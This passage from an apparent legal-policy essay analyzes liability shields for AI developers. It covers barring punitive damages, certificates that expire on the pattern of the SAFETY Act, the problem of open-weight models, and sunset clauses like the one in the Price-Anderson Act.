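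Some developers might still refuse to join, as Ball predicts, if they already expect to win most lawsuits. In the example, developers join because they would face strict liability outside the scheme, which makes even an imperfect defense valuable. A legislature that wants to attract developers with a modest reward may therefore have to make the law outside the scheme stricter.

### Barring only punitive damages

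A shield that bars only punitive damages barely weakens deterrence in the largest cases. A developer with $4 billion would already lose everything to compensatory damages from a $10 billion disaster, so punitive damages could not increase its loss. The shield would therefore save that developer nothing and give it no reason to adopt a standard. In the six-developer example, the shield would leave every developer's choice unchanged.

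The bar on punitive damages would be worth much more to a rich developer that had behaved badly. If a jury could add punitive damages equal to the victims' loss, a developer with $131 billion might owe $20 billion after the cyberattack instead of $10 billion. But if the legislature added the usual exclusion for recklessness, the bar would apply mainly in states that allow punitive damages for gross negligence, and careful developers would gain almost nothing from it.

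A bar could be more harmful in smaller cases, where it would rule out both Weil's awards for near misses and the higher damages Schmitz would use when victims seldom sue. A legislature that wants to offer this reward could limit it to suits over catastrophic harm, where ordinary damages are already enormous.

### Protection that expires

Expiry dates can reduce the harm from an outdated standard, but how much depends on how long protection lasts. Suppose again that developers discover that account monitoring would prevent $20 million of expected harm a year, but will add it only when their certificates come up for renewal under a revised standard. If they make the discovery at a random point in the certificate's life, the average wait is half its term. The delay therefore allows an average of $10 million of expected harm with a one-year certificate and $50 million with a five-year certificate.

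A SAFETY Act designation normally lasts five years, and anything the seller deploys during that period stays protected for as long as it remains in use. This may be reasonable for a bomb detector, which the seller cannot easily redesign after installing it in an airport. It would be a poor rule for an AI model on the developer's own servers, because the developer could stop improving the safeguards and keep its protection. If protection were permanent and depended on the release date, developers would also have an incentive to rush out a model before a stricter standard took effect.

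The SAFETY Act's rules for products still under test are a better precedent for AI. According to PSPA's *Safety Act Designation*, protection for these products should normally last no more than 36 months and covers only acts that occur during that period. If an AI shield likewise covered only harm that occurred while the certificate was valid, the developer of a hosted model would have to keep meeting the current standard or withdraw the model.

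Open-weight models don't fit this rule well, because their developers cannot recall them. If protection ended with the certificate, a developer could be liable for a model it had released years earlier and no longer controlled. If protection were permanent, the developer would have no reason to consider how criminals might modify the model later. One compromise is to set the length of protection at release and apply ordinary negligence law after it expires. A court would then ask whether the release was reasonable given what the developer knew at the time.

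The legislature can also put an expiry date on the shield itself, so that protection ends unless lawmakers vote to renew it. This would let them respond to new evidence, but it may not make them more sceptical of the shield. In 1957, Congress limited the Price-Anderson Act's nuclear liability scheme to ten years, and it has since extended the scheme repeatedly.
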